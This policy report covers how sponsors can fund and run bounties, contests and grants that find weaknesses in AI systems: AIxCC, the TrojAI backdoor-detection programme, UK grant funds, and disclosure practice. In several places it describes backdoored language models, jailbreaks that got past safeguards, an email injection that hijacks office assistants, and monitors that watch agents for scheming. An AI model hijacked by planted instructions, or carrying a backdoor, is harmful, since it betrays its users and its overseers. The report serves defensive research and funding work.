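Software can do much of the first sorting. Theori (2025) describes how its AIxCC system handled alarms from a conventional code-checking tool. About 99.9% of the alarms were false. A model gave each alarm a quick score for about $0.001, and an agent examined the top 20% for about $0.50 each. Sorting 1,000 reports this way would cost about $101. If the system passed 100 reports to human reviewers and wrongly discarded five of the 50 valid ones, the total cost per valid finding would fall from $4,000 to about $450.

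The discarded reports are a serious drawback, because an unfamiliar kind of attack may look implausible to a model. AIxCC's results also suggest caution about letting a model decide alone. In the final, Shellphish's system correctly assessed nine of 13 bug reports and 42-b3yond-6ug's correctly assessed ten, while calling every report valid would have been right for eight. A sponsor should therefore have people read a random sample of rejected reports and let researchers appeal.

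Rerunning an attack on an AI model is a better first test than asking whether the report sounds convincing. Each researcher could submit a small package that the sponsor's software runs 20 times against the target. If each run costs five cents, testing 1,000 reports costs $1,000. If 100 reports pass, including all 50 valid ones, reviewing those 100 by hand at $200 each brings the total to $21,000, or $420 per valid finding. This works only for repeatable attacks with a clear test of success, so reports to an open category still need human readers.

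Charging for rejected reports would discourage guessing. With a $5,000 reward, a machine-written report with a 1% chance of success is worth $50 on average and costs almost nothing to produce. A charge of just over $50 for each rejected report would make sending it unprofitable, but would also deter students and anyone who doubted the judges. A fairer way to limit guessing is to let a newcomer have only two reports under review at a time, and raise the limit after each valid finding.

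### Other ways to game a programme

Sponsors should watch for several other tactics, some of which honest researchers can fall into by accident.

| Tactic | Sign | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting duplicates | One fix stops several reported attacks | Pay once for each underlying weakness |
| Splitting one flaw into many | Several reports from one person differ only in minor details | Group related reports before setting the reward |
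| Tuning to a public leaderboard | Results fall sharply on unseen cases | Decide the ranking on hidden cases, and limit scored attempts |
| Hoarding | Reports arrive in a rush at the deadline or after a reward increase | Reduce the value over time, or top up recent rewards after an increase |
| Planting a flaw to find | The flaw is new, and the finder or an associate could have inserted it | Freeze the target before announcing the programme, and exclude people who had access to it |

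Duplicates and split findings are hard to judge because people can reasonably disagree about where one weakness ends and another begins. AIxCC counted two proofs as duplicates if they triggered the same underlying flaw. The organisers judged this partly by comparing crashes and partly by checking whether a prepared patch stopped both. But five of the planted flaws in one program were the same mistake repeated on different lines of a single function. The organisers counted them as five flaws, and some systems fixed all five with one patch.

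If an attack on an AI model works on ten different tasks and the sponsor pays $5,000 per task, the finder earns $50,000 for one idea. The sponsor could instead pay $5,000 for the weakness and $250 for each additional task, for a total of $7,250. The finder would still have a reason to show how far the problem extends.

A sponsor can also reward variety directly. In its semifinal, AIxCC multiplied each team's score by a number between one and two that rose with the number of kinds of flaw its system had found and patched. If the challenges contained seven kinds, the multiplier was 1.33 for one kind, 1.67 for three, and 2 for all seven, so the second and third kinds together added as much as the last four. AIxCC dropped this multiplier in the final, but it would suit a contest on AI models where many entrants repeat the same few attacks.

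Keeping some tests secret makes it harder to tune an entry to the scoring. The semifinal's organisers withheld some tests to catch patches that worked only on the published ones. Gray Swan likewise planned to keep its collection of attacks private. If entrants can submit as often as they like, they can learn a little about the secret tests from each score, so organisers should use new tests to decide the final ranking.

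Hoarding findings leaves other people exposed while a researcher waits for more money. AIxCC discouraged hoarding by lowering the value of findings over time, but this also encouraged unchecked submissions. A standing bounty doesn't need to lower its rewards over time, because a researcher who waits may lose the reward to someone else. The main risk of hoarding comes when researchers expect the sponsor to raise its rewards. Promising the new rate to anyone who reported a similar finding in the previous 90 days would remove most of the reason to wait.

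Someone who can alter a model's training data could plant a backdoor and have a friend claim the reward for finding it. Dated copies of the model and records of who supplied its data would help expose this. When organisers plant flaws themselves, entrants may look for signs of the organisers' work instead of searching for flaws. AIxCC prohibited entrants from comparing its altered programs with the public originals or trying to recognise the organisers' coding style.

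No list of gaming tactics will be complete. AIxCC's organisers admitted that they could not rule out loopholes in their scoring, and told teams that exploiting one without addressing real flaws would violate the spirit of the contest. If a problem arose during a round, DARPA could give the finalists a list of options and 24 hours to vote, and its programme manager would break any tie. This prevents the organisers from quietly changing the rules to suit one team, but it gives a vote to teams that profit from a loophole. A sponsor could instead appoint an independent arbiter before the contest opens.

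## Running grants for slower research

A grant can pay for searches that take months or years, but a sponsor that collects only progress reports and papers may learn too late that nobody can use the results. The best protection is to run the researchers' work on hidden test cases within the first few months. TrojAI, a US intelligence programme on backdoors in AI models, repeatedly tested its detectors this way, which showed where they failed.

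### Searches that outlast a bounty

Some failures take so long to appear that finding them requires a grant. Suppose an AI office assistant starts sending messages to the wrong people about once in every 100 months of use. To have a 95% chance of seeing this, a team needs about 300 months of simulated use, such as 50 copies of the assistant running for six months. Running 300 copies for one month would be quicker but would miss any failure that depends on several months of accumulated memory.

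Backdoor detection is slow for a different reason. Scoring a detector requires a large set of models, each already known to have a backdoor or not, and somebody has to make them. TrojAI's organisers used 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor, and trained another 28,235 that were surplus or not accurate enough to use. No researcher would do that in the hope of a reward. The same is true of most work on new test methods, which produces no findings until the test is finished.

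### How TrojAI tested its researchers

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2020 and extended it in 2022. It hired research teams as contractors to develop methods and did not pay them per backdoor found. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of rounds that began with image recognition and moved on to text, malware detection, simulated robots and finally language models.

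In each round, the organisers published training models and said which ones had backdoors. Each team built a detector and sent it to NIST as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on hidden models, on machines cut off from the internet, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, which let them tune a detector to the hidden models by trial and error. NIST kept a further set of models to check for this.

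The organisers made the rounds harder by giving the teams fewer training models, from 1,000 in the first round in June 2020 to two in one of the last, in October 2024. A buyer checking a single model from an unknown supplier would have similarly little to learn from.

The organisers also had to change the scoring. At first they used cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that gave a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor lost 2.3 points, and one that gave it 99.9% lost 6.9, although a buyer would have rejected the model either way. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection. The organisers then switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

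In 2024 they added rounds on removing backdoors, scored by

fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success removed) × (share of the model's accuracy kept)

A repair that cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% and the model's accuracy from 60% to 54% would score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The best score on a late-2024 leaderboard for language models was 0.52. An entry named after NIST's sample code scored 0.45, so the specialists were not far ahead of it.

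### What TrojAI found

Two approaches to detecting backdoors worked. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. It is fast and works well on small models, but gets worse as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful approach, especially on the larger models of the later rounds.

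Reese and colleagues also found that methods built for images often failed on text, and that detectors tended to overfit to the details of a round. Some clean models had learned false shortcuts that behaved much like backdoors, which caused false alarms. They consider the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of any one team, which is a good reason to fund several groups with different ideas.

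The most useful result for a grant manager came from a follow-up test. In a 2024 round on language models, four teams' best detectors each scored a perfect 1 on a hidden set of 12 models. The organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. A sponsor that had stopped at the perfect scores would have thought the problem solved. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the same change had lowered most detectors' scores very little.

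Reese and colleagues conclude that the scale of today's language models makes traditional detection methods obsolete. TrojAI produced only limited evidence for this, though it may be right. Just 194 of the programme's 19,264 models were in the language-model rounds, and the largest had nine billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. The programme's public collection of test models is a more certain contribution, which other researchers can use to check new detectors.

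DARPA ran a similar programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which funded defences against inputs designed to fool a model. GARD researchers released a shared test platform called Armory. Reese and colleagues expect other DARPA and IARPA programmes to continue TrojAI's work.

### British and American grants

The UK AI Security Institute has run three grant funds since 2024, all of which cover more than finding weaknesses. The figures below also include a US award and, for comparison, a fund backed by AI companies.

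| Programme | Money | Awards | Size of each award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants, UK | £4 million at first, due to rise to £8.5 million | 20 | Up to £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund, UK | £5 million | At least 25, if it spends everything | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project, UK-led | £27 million | 60 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| National Science Foundation award to Indiana University | $1.18 million | 1 | $1.18 million |
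| AI Safety Fund, one group of awards | More than $5 million | 11 | About $450,000 on average |

Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives the budget for the Systemic Safety Grants. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 winning projects, which had 12 months each. Judging by their titles, only a handful of the projects, such as an Oxford one on agents that operate computers, look for weaknesses in AI systems themselves. Others deal with workers' skills, misinformation and the use of AI in courts.

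The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, is more relevant because it covers misuse and attacks on safeguards. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives its total as £5 million. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, applicants should propose research that would not happen without the money. This condition is sensible but hard to check, because every applicant has a reason to claim they meet it.

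The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) confirms that projects on new threats were eligible. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If all of it went to the first 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

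The AI Security Institute promised in its announcement of the awards, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, to open another round in the summer of 2026. It later wrote on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The prospect of another grant gives researchers less incentive when funders change plans like this.

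The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has made a more targeted award, a $1.18 million grant to Indiana University. Darth Sahara (2026) describes it in *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях*, a report for the Russian technology site iXBT. Sagar Samtani's team will identify the open models that scientists use most and map their weaknesses, including backdoors and leaks of patient data. The team will then build tools that help scientists choose safer models and generate fixes. It will test these tools with Jetstream2, an NSF cloud service that supports hundreds of federally funded research projects, so the likely users are involved from the start.

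Testing AI models used in science is a good use of public money because a tampered model could produce a false result that looks genuine. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2026) notes that red teaming has rarely been used in scientific research. Its VERITAS project will have an engineer review selected AI projects before deployment and will train students to spot poisoned data.

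NSF also makes smaller awards. Its $250,000 *EAGER* grant pays the National Academy of Sciences to write a research agenda for AI security, which can help sponsors choose topics but will not contain findings. NSF gave Purdue University $410,000 to trace how open models descend from one another and detect illicit changes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes industry grants of similar size, including one to Apollo Research for monitors that watch AI agents for scheming.

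### Choosing projects

Demand for these grants is high. The Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications, or at most 7.5%. The Systemic Safety Grants funded a similar share, 20 of more than 300, and needed over 150 outside reviewers to draw up a shortlist of 82.

A short first application saves researchers a lot of work because only those shortlisted have to write a full proposal. The Alignment Project had 800 applicants and shortlisted 101. With those numbers, if a short application takes 10 hours and a full proposal takes 40, researchers would spend about 12,000 hours on applications instead of 32,000.

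The Alignment Project's applicants had to meet all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. A member of the institute's staff, called a research sponsor, then spent about three weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its plan. The sponsor could not sit on the panel that assessed the final proposals, because someone who helped write a proposal tends to favour it. Other programmes should copy this rule.

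Using AI to thin out applications is risky. Funders can check a reported jailbreak by rerunning it, but they have no such test for a proposal in an unfamiliar line of research, so a wrong rejection is much harder to notice. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that a publicly funded British network had used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person read them. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported that the network, CRANE, agreed to review all the applications again after academics protested. AI could still check eligibility or find suitable reviewers.

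Sponsors also need to know who would gain from the topics they choose. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends specifications for high-quality red teaming and protocols for auditing AI companies. Three of its contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells both services, and they disclose that the recommendations could enlarge their market. Their advice may still be good, but they should not help decide which grants to fund.

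### Paying in stages

The UK institute pays its grants monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones. This limits how much public money a failing project can use, but it can exclude small organisations. A team that spends £20,000 a month and waits 30 days for each payment has to find £40,000 before it receives anything. Unlike a university, a three-person non-profit may be unable to cover that. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases, but a sponsor that wants small teams should routinely pay the first two months up front.

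The choice of milestones matters more than their timing. If a team gets its next payment only when its idea works, the grant works like a prize, and the team will choose an idea that is sure to work. If the team gets paid for any progress report, the grant can fail without anyone noticing. The team publishes papers, presents them at conferences and files a good final report, but nobody outside the team ever uses its methods to detect a backdoor or reproduce a failure.

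A better milestone requires the team to submit to a test, whatever the score. TrojAI's official results counted only programs that NIST could run without their authors and retrain on new models. A sponsor could set a similar test for each kind of research after about four months:

| Research | Early test | Sign of a quiet failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting backdoors | The sponsor runs the detector on hidden models, some with unreliable backdoors | It works only on the team's own models |
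| Building a test method | A second laboratory applies the method to the same models | The two laboratories rank the models differently |
| Studying slow failures | The sponsor secretly alters one simulated agent so that it drifts, and waits for the team to notice | The team has collected anecdotes but misses the altered agent |

A poor score should not end a grant automatically, because a careful account of what went wrong can help other teams avoid repeating a failed approach. The sponsor could reasonably give a team with a clear explanation two months to try again, and stop funding a team that has nothing to run or cannot explain its result. It should still pay a team it stops funding for a final month to write up what it tried.

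The Alignment Project's terms are less specific. If a team cannot finish, the funders hold a review and may end the grant or ask for part of the money back unless the team has valid reasons. The threat of repayment could discourage teams from admitting early, when it is most useful, that an idea has failed. A sponsor should ask for money back only if it was misused.

The grant also has to last long enough for the study. The UK institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The office-assistant study above needs six months of running time, so it would take about a year with preparation and analysis. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university, which is a real risk for a two-year study. The sponsor could instead let the grant move with the researcher.

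### Models, computing and publication

A long study needs a model that doesn't change, so the sponsor should get the developer's written promise to keep the same version available until the grant ends, and for a few months afterwards to let others check the results. If the model is open, the sponsor can store a copy instead. As with a contest, the right depth of access depends on the research, but a grantee will need access for much longer.

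Computing should have its own budget, because costs are hard to predict and a team that runs out may cut the most demanding tests. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing and credits for commercial models, and will consider dedicated hardware when security requires it. The sponsor also needs computing to check the results. NIST began TrojAI with six graphics processors to run the teams' detectors, but even a small programme would need more than that to test today's large models.

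Light, regular reporting works better than long documents. The Alignment Project typically asks for a monthly call with the research sponsor, a few agreed measures of progress and a final report. The sponsor may learn from a call that the team has not yet hired anyone or is still waiting for access to a model, though not whether a detector works.

The Alignment Project decides restrictions on publication case by case, depending on who provides the money. That leaves researchers in a weak position, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all support the fund and a project might find a serious flaw in one of their models. The grant agreement should set the publication rules in advance. It could set a 90-day limit for coordinated disclosure and require the team to leave out details that would let others cause serious harm. No funder should be able to veto a result about its own product. The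 agreement should also require teams to publish negative results, since a journal may not want them.

The Alignment Project has a good rule on ownership. Researchers own what they create, but the funders receive a permanent free licence to use it and can license it to others. The public can then use a detector even if the team that built it later forms a company or loses interest.

### Adding a prize to a grant

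AIxCC combined grants and prizes in stages. About 24% of the award money went to the seven small firms before they had built anything, 47% to the finalists and 29% to the top three. The early money allowed firms to compete even if they could not pay engineers for a year on the chance of winning. Trail of Bits, one of the seven, finished second. Most of the later money went to teams that had passed a hard semifinal, so the semifinal also determined which teams stopped receiving funding.

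A British sponsor would need to check its legal powers before copying this. Under the Alignment Project's rules, a company may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 of a common type of public aid within three financial years. The project instead offers for-profit companies venture capital in exchange for a share of the company. Venture capital could suit a firm with a product to sell, but not one whose main output will be a public test.

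TrojAI combined paid research with a scored test, and anyone could enter its leaderboard. Reese and colleagues admit they had hoped for more involvement from outside researchers. Outsiders had to do much of the same work as the funded teams without the same funding. A prize for the best detector on a final hidden set might have attracted more of them, and would have shown whether IARPA had picked the right teams.

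### Dividing £5 million

The example budget below is for a sponsor that wants to find backdoors and slow failures in AI agents as well as ordinary attacks. It excludes the cost of the sponsor's own staff.

| Part | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | £2.5 million | Eight four-month grants of £75,000, five extensions of £300,000, and £400,000 of computing |
| Bounties | £1.2 million | About 60 findings at an average of £15,000, a £200,000 prize for the best backdoor detector, and £100,000 in reserve |
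| Triage | £0.5 million | 750 reviews by hand at £200 each, £250,000 for hidden tests, and £100,000 for experts to check the largest claims |
| Follow-up | £0.8 million | £500,000 to help people use the results, £200,000 to retest findings on new models, and £100,000 for an outside evaluation |

Grants get half the money because developers and independent researchers are least likely to pay for slow research themselves. At £110,000 a year for each researcher, £75,000 pays for two people for four months, and an extension funds them for another 16 months. Starting with eight teams and continuing with five costs £2.1 million, excluding computing. Funding all eight for the full 20 months would cost £3 million, so the early test saves £900,000 while still letting eight teams try their ideas.

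The bounty share is smaller because this sponsor can buy attacks one at a time and stop when the money runs out. The reserve lets the sponsor pay for valid reports that arrive just before the bounty closes. The detector prize is open to people without a grant, including the three teams that did not get an extension.

If one report in nine is valid, as in Hack the Pentagon, 60 findings will mean about 540 reports, so money for 750 reviews leaves room for about 210 more. Half the triage budget goes to hidden tests because the grants depend on them. The sponsor could spend much less on these tests if it can reuse TrojAI's models for some of them. Follow-up gets more money than triage because a detector needs maintenance, and a finding about this year's model may not apply to next year's.

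A sponsor interested only in jailbreaks should move most of the grant money into bounties. A sponsor that needs to inspect a particular model before buying it should move about £500,000 from the bounties to a contract. The split should also change as results come in. If only three of the eight teams earn an extension, the sponsor should spend the remaining £600,000 on new four-month grants or a larger detector prize instead of extending two projects that failed.

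## Getting findings to the people who can fix them

UK government departments fixed every critical flaw found in their 2026 hackathons, largely because they owned the code. Most programmes have a harder job. AIxCC produced seven free systems for finding and repairing bugs, but hardly anyone outside the original teams could run them. A US government report on weaknesses in AI models was never published. A sponsor can reduce the risk of unusable tools and unpublished findings at modest cost by planning the handoff before launch.

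### Why outsiders could not run the AIxCC systems

All seven AIxCC finalists published their code, as the prize rules required. More than half a year later, in March 2026, Chin and colleagues examined it and concluded that the systems remained largely unusable outside the teams that had built them.

Part of the problem was duplicated infrastructure. Each team had written its own software to track spending on language models, choose which model to call, and rebuild and test patched programs. Five of the seven had started from the same open-source tool for connecting to models. Whenever a model provider changes its interface, every team has to update its own version, and a team that has moved on to other work has little reason to do so.

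The systems also depended on a Microsoft Azure set-up that closed after the final, so someone with all the code for Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, still could not run it on a new project. Atlantis needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, and it requests more capacity from Azure as it runs.

The third barrier was that nobody could separate the systems into reusable parts. If one system has the best fuzzer and another writes the best patches, a researcher who wants both has to rebuild one of those parts inside the other system. AIxCC scored whole systems, so it is also hard to tell which parts are worth reusing.

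"Largely unusable" is slightly too harsh, since Chin and colleagues credit four of the seven teams with a later standalone version or a guide to running the system locally. They were also presenting their own remedy, a framework called OSS-CRS. It provides one set of shared services for the systems, runs on an ordinary machine, and works with more than 1,000 projects already set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service. The user writes one file that names the systems to run and limits what each may spend, because a single system can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

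Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis to OSS-CRS and found ten unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them high-severity. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the count had reached 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects by April, including the programming language PHP. Diecks works on the programme for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which adopted OSS-CRS as one of its own projects that month. The finalist team Fuzzing Brain has also donated its system to the foundation. A tool with a permanent host is less likely to be abandoned when a student graduates or a company changes direction.

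The open-source rule gave the public permission to use the systems but didn't make them practical to use. A sponsor should hold back the last payment until someone outside the team has installed the tool on an ordinary machine, run it on a new target and understood the result. It could also supply the shared services itself so that each team doesn't have to build them. AIxCC's finalists lost many points to failures in this kind of supporting software, though some teams might find a standard set-up restrictive.

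### Paying teams to use their tools

After the final, DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked how they worked with the maintainers. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA had awarded them $830,000 by then.

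That is exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, which is hard to reconcile with a cap per project, because thirty-odd projects at $10,000 each would total little more than $300,000. Either DARPA often paid several teams for work on the same project, or the cap worked differently in practice.

The follow-up was good value on either reading. For less than 3% of AIxCC's original prize money, DARPA got more than three times as many real flaws as the final had produced. This comparison makes the follow-up look better than it was, because the contest had already paid for the systems. Cybersecurity Dive also doesn't report how many of the flaws the maintainers fixed. Still, the result suggests that sponsors should keep some money for after a contest, when the tools exist and their makers are about to move on to other work.

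The teams had to adapt their systems because AIxCC's scoring software had accepted raw data, whereas maintainers needed reports they could read. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Diecks says maintainers of some projects thought it too aggressive for a team to introduce itself by submitting an AI-written patch straight to their queue. The foundation's working group suggested opening a discussion first, explaining how the system found the flaw, and attaching the patch for consideration. The maintainers of CUPS, a printing system, were very appreciative of a team that sent fixes and extended the project's own tests.

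OpenSSF advised AIxCC's organisers during the contest but did not deal with the teams until after the final, to keep the competition fair. The introductions then took months. A sponsor could avoid that delay by asking maintainers beforehand how they want to receive reports and giving every team the same answers.

Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. DARPA has briefed several of the councils these industries use to coordinate, but Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at the third-placed team, Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators. Some operators did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, and others thought their own security staff were enough. Some were interested but could not get permission, and Nighswander called this red tape the biggest limitation so far.

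The main exception is medical devices. Trail of Bits works with the US Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in them, and its engineer Michael Brown says the project has fixed many through partnerships with healthcare providers and their suppliers. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for this, because the software in such devices usually comes as machine code, without the source code that the company's AIxCC system reads. So the best example of uptake required a government department with the right contacts and a purpose-built tool, and publishing the contest code would not have been enough.

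Other operators may still benefit, since their suppliers use many of the open-source packages the teams have repaired. But operators often struggle to test patches on customised equipment, and some of it cannot be patched at all.

### The UK hackathons

The British government had a much shorter route from finding a flaw to fixing it. In 2026 its Government Cyber Coordination Centre held weekly hackathons in which officials used leading AI models to search the public code of nine government organisations. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month, for £13,000 in model costs.

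That works out at about £32 per finding, excluding the time of everyone who took part. Departments already knew about some of the 407 flaws and had contained them by other means. One of the most serious flaws let any outsider who posted a specially written comment run their own code on a machine used in building an important digital service.

The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, says the government "discovered and patched hundreds". The centre says only that departments patched critical and high-risk flaws they judged exploitable, and doesn't say how many they patched.

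To sort its findings, one team passed each set of code through six AI stages, each of which challenged the previous stage's findings, and a person then checked every line. In one case the AI lowered its rating of a flaw once it had information that a backup mechanism was in place. The centre concluded that "Finding isn't the same as fixing", because each flaw still had to go through the department's normal process for reviewing and installing patches. But the department already had that process, and the people who ran it answered to the organisation that had found the flaw.

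The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same advantage when it spent two weeks searching its own cloud platform for mistakes. AISI describes the exercise in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. A department that sponsors a contest on a company's chatbot doesn't have this advantage.

### The US report that never came out

In October 2024 the best performers from the ARIA pilot tested AI products from four companies at a security conference in Virginia. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems revealed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. The exercise also tested NIST's list of AI risks, and some of the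 list's categories were reportedly too vague to use.

The organisers completed a report, but the government did not publish it. People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected resistance to work on diversity and inclusion, and another theory is that the government's attention had moved to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so all these explanations rest on unnamed sources. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the testers' report was never published. It mentions the date, January 2025, but leaves readers to infer the reason.

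Some details have since been published. In October 2025, Kennedy and colleagues described the design of the exercise but called its sponsor an "undisclosed U.S. government partner" and did not list the 139 methods. The next month, NIST (2025) published results from the ARIA pilot, which was a separate exercise. The full report still does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether the 139 methods were new or would work a second time.

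The four companies had representatives at the event and could act on what they saw. Other developers whose models had the same gaps in Gujarati or Telugu learned nothing until the press coverage in August 2025, which gave only a few examples. Companies using NIST's list of risks did not get the testers' full criticism of it. The administration's own AI plan of July 2025 called for the kind of testing the report described.

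Freedom of information law is not a dependable way to get such material released. In autumn 2026 a White House office declined to hand over key documents about the government's voluntary framework for testing AI, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office had reached an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for information. The documents were about the framework, not test results, but a sponsor that wants its findings to survive a change of government should commit in advance to publishing them.

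### Who receives a flaw that affects several developers

Suppose a tester writes one email that hijacks office assistants built on models from three companies. All three developers need to know, and so do the firms that sell the assistants, because those firms decide whether an assistant can pay an invoice without asking. Nobody has settled who is responsible for what. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as work still to do. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.

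Existing reporting forms add to the difficulty. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, eight coordinate with other organisations in some way, and only three accept anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while the form for MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI has 53. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, its version, how the finder accessed it and the finder's location. Of these details, most forms ask only for the model's name.

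Longpre and colleagues have built a single form, FLARE-AI, so that finders don't have to fill in several. The finder answers a few questions that classify the problem, and the form then shows only the fields that apply, six of which are always required. The finder can then send one standard report to several developers, coordinators and public databases, or download it and handle the rest privately. They designed the form using comments from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The conditional questions are a compromise between finders, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted more detail.

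The form also includes a warning about material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children. Only one of the 12 older systems had such a warning. Without it, a well-meaning tester could commit a crime by attaching such material as evidence.

FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send, but it cannot make developers act on them. Sending a working attack to many recipients also makes it more likely to leak. For a public programme, it is probably safest for the sponsor to send each affected developer the same report on the same day, with the same deadline, and to keep details of one company's system from the others. A shared deadline matters because the first company to announce a fix may reveal the method to people who want to use it on its rivals.

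### What a fix is, and how to test it again

A single finding may need more than one fix. CyberScoop describes researchers who combined software vulnerabilities with a known way of hijacking an AI agent, which let them take over another user's agent half the time. Repairing the software would stop that attack, but an attacker could still use the hijacking technique elsewhere. In the office assistant example, the developer could train its model to ignore instructions in emails, while the seller could require a person to approve each payment. The seller's fix is more reliable because it protects the money even when the model follows a malicious instruction.

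A developer may decide not to fix a flaw because the fix would make the model refuse too many ordinary requests, or because an outside filter already catches the attack. That can be reasonable, but the sponsor should ask for the decision and the reason in writing so that users of the model can judge it.

Retesting has to allow for chance. If a fix cut an attack's success rate from 60% to 10%, 20 new attempts would still have a 12% chance of producing no successes. Three hundred attempts without a success rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, and at five cents each they cost $15. The sponsor should also send some harmless requests to check that the model is still useful, and try reworded versions of the attack that the developer has not seen. Otherwise a model that had only learned to refuse one phrase could pass, like the AI-written software patches that passed every automatic check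 but were still wrong.

Close access makes retesting more informative. CyberScoop reports that between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave AISI access to prototypes of its safeguards, models with the safeguards removed, and its internal monitoring tools. But a sponsor can lose access. In June 2026, according to Muncaster, the US government barred non-American users from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which left it unclear how the ban would affect the British hackathons. A foreign sponsor should therefore agree in advance on who will run the retest if it loses access.

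### What stays confidential

The public needs to know what kind of weakness a tester found, which versions it affected, how often the attack worked before and after the fix, and whether each developer responded. The sponsor can publish all of this without printing the attack, and can keep the exact wording private for as long as it would help someone cause serious harm. It can also withhold personal data and the names of testers who want to stay anonymous, and it should withhold the reworded attacks it uses for retesting.

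Delaying publication until there is a fix works best when the fix reaches everyone. A company can replace the model behind its chatbot overnight, but people who have downloaded an open model may run the old version for years, so a 90-day delay does little to protect them. For an open model, the sponsor should publish a defence that users can add themselves, such as a filter or a limit on what the model can do, and wait longer before releasing the attack.

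Confidentiality should never depend on whether a result embarrasses the company or the government. An independent person could decide which details are too dangerous to publish, without the power to withhold the rest of the report.

### Gold Eagle

The US government now has a central office for some of this work, called Gold Eagle, though it deals with ordinary software. It launched on 14 July 2026 under Executive Order 14409, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws that people have found with AI, checks them, removes duplicates and helps coordinate patches. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security.

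Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and it mainly coordinates repairs instead of ordering companies to make them. At its launch, the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). But the disclosure expert Katie Moussouris said in an August 2026 Cybersecurity Dive article that checking reports before they reach maintainers, and sending fixes to everyone affected, would have "real value if it is executed well". Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thought the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they could do about it. The government also knows more than most companies about which industries foreign hackers are targeting.

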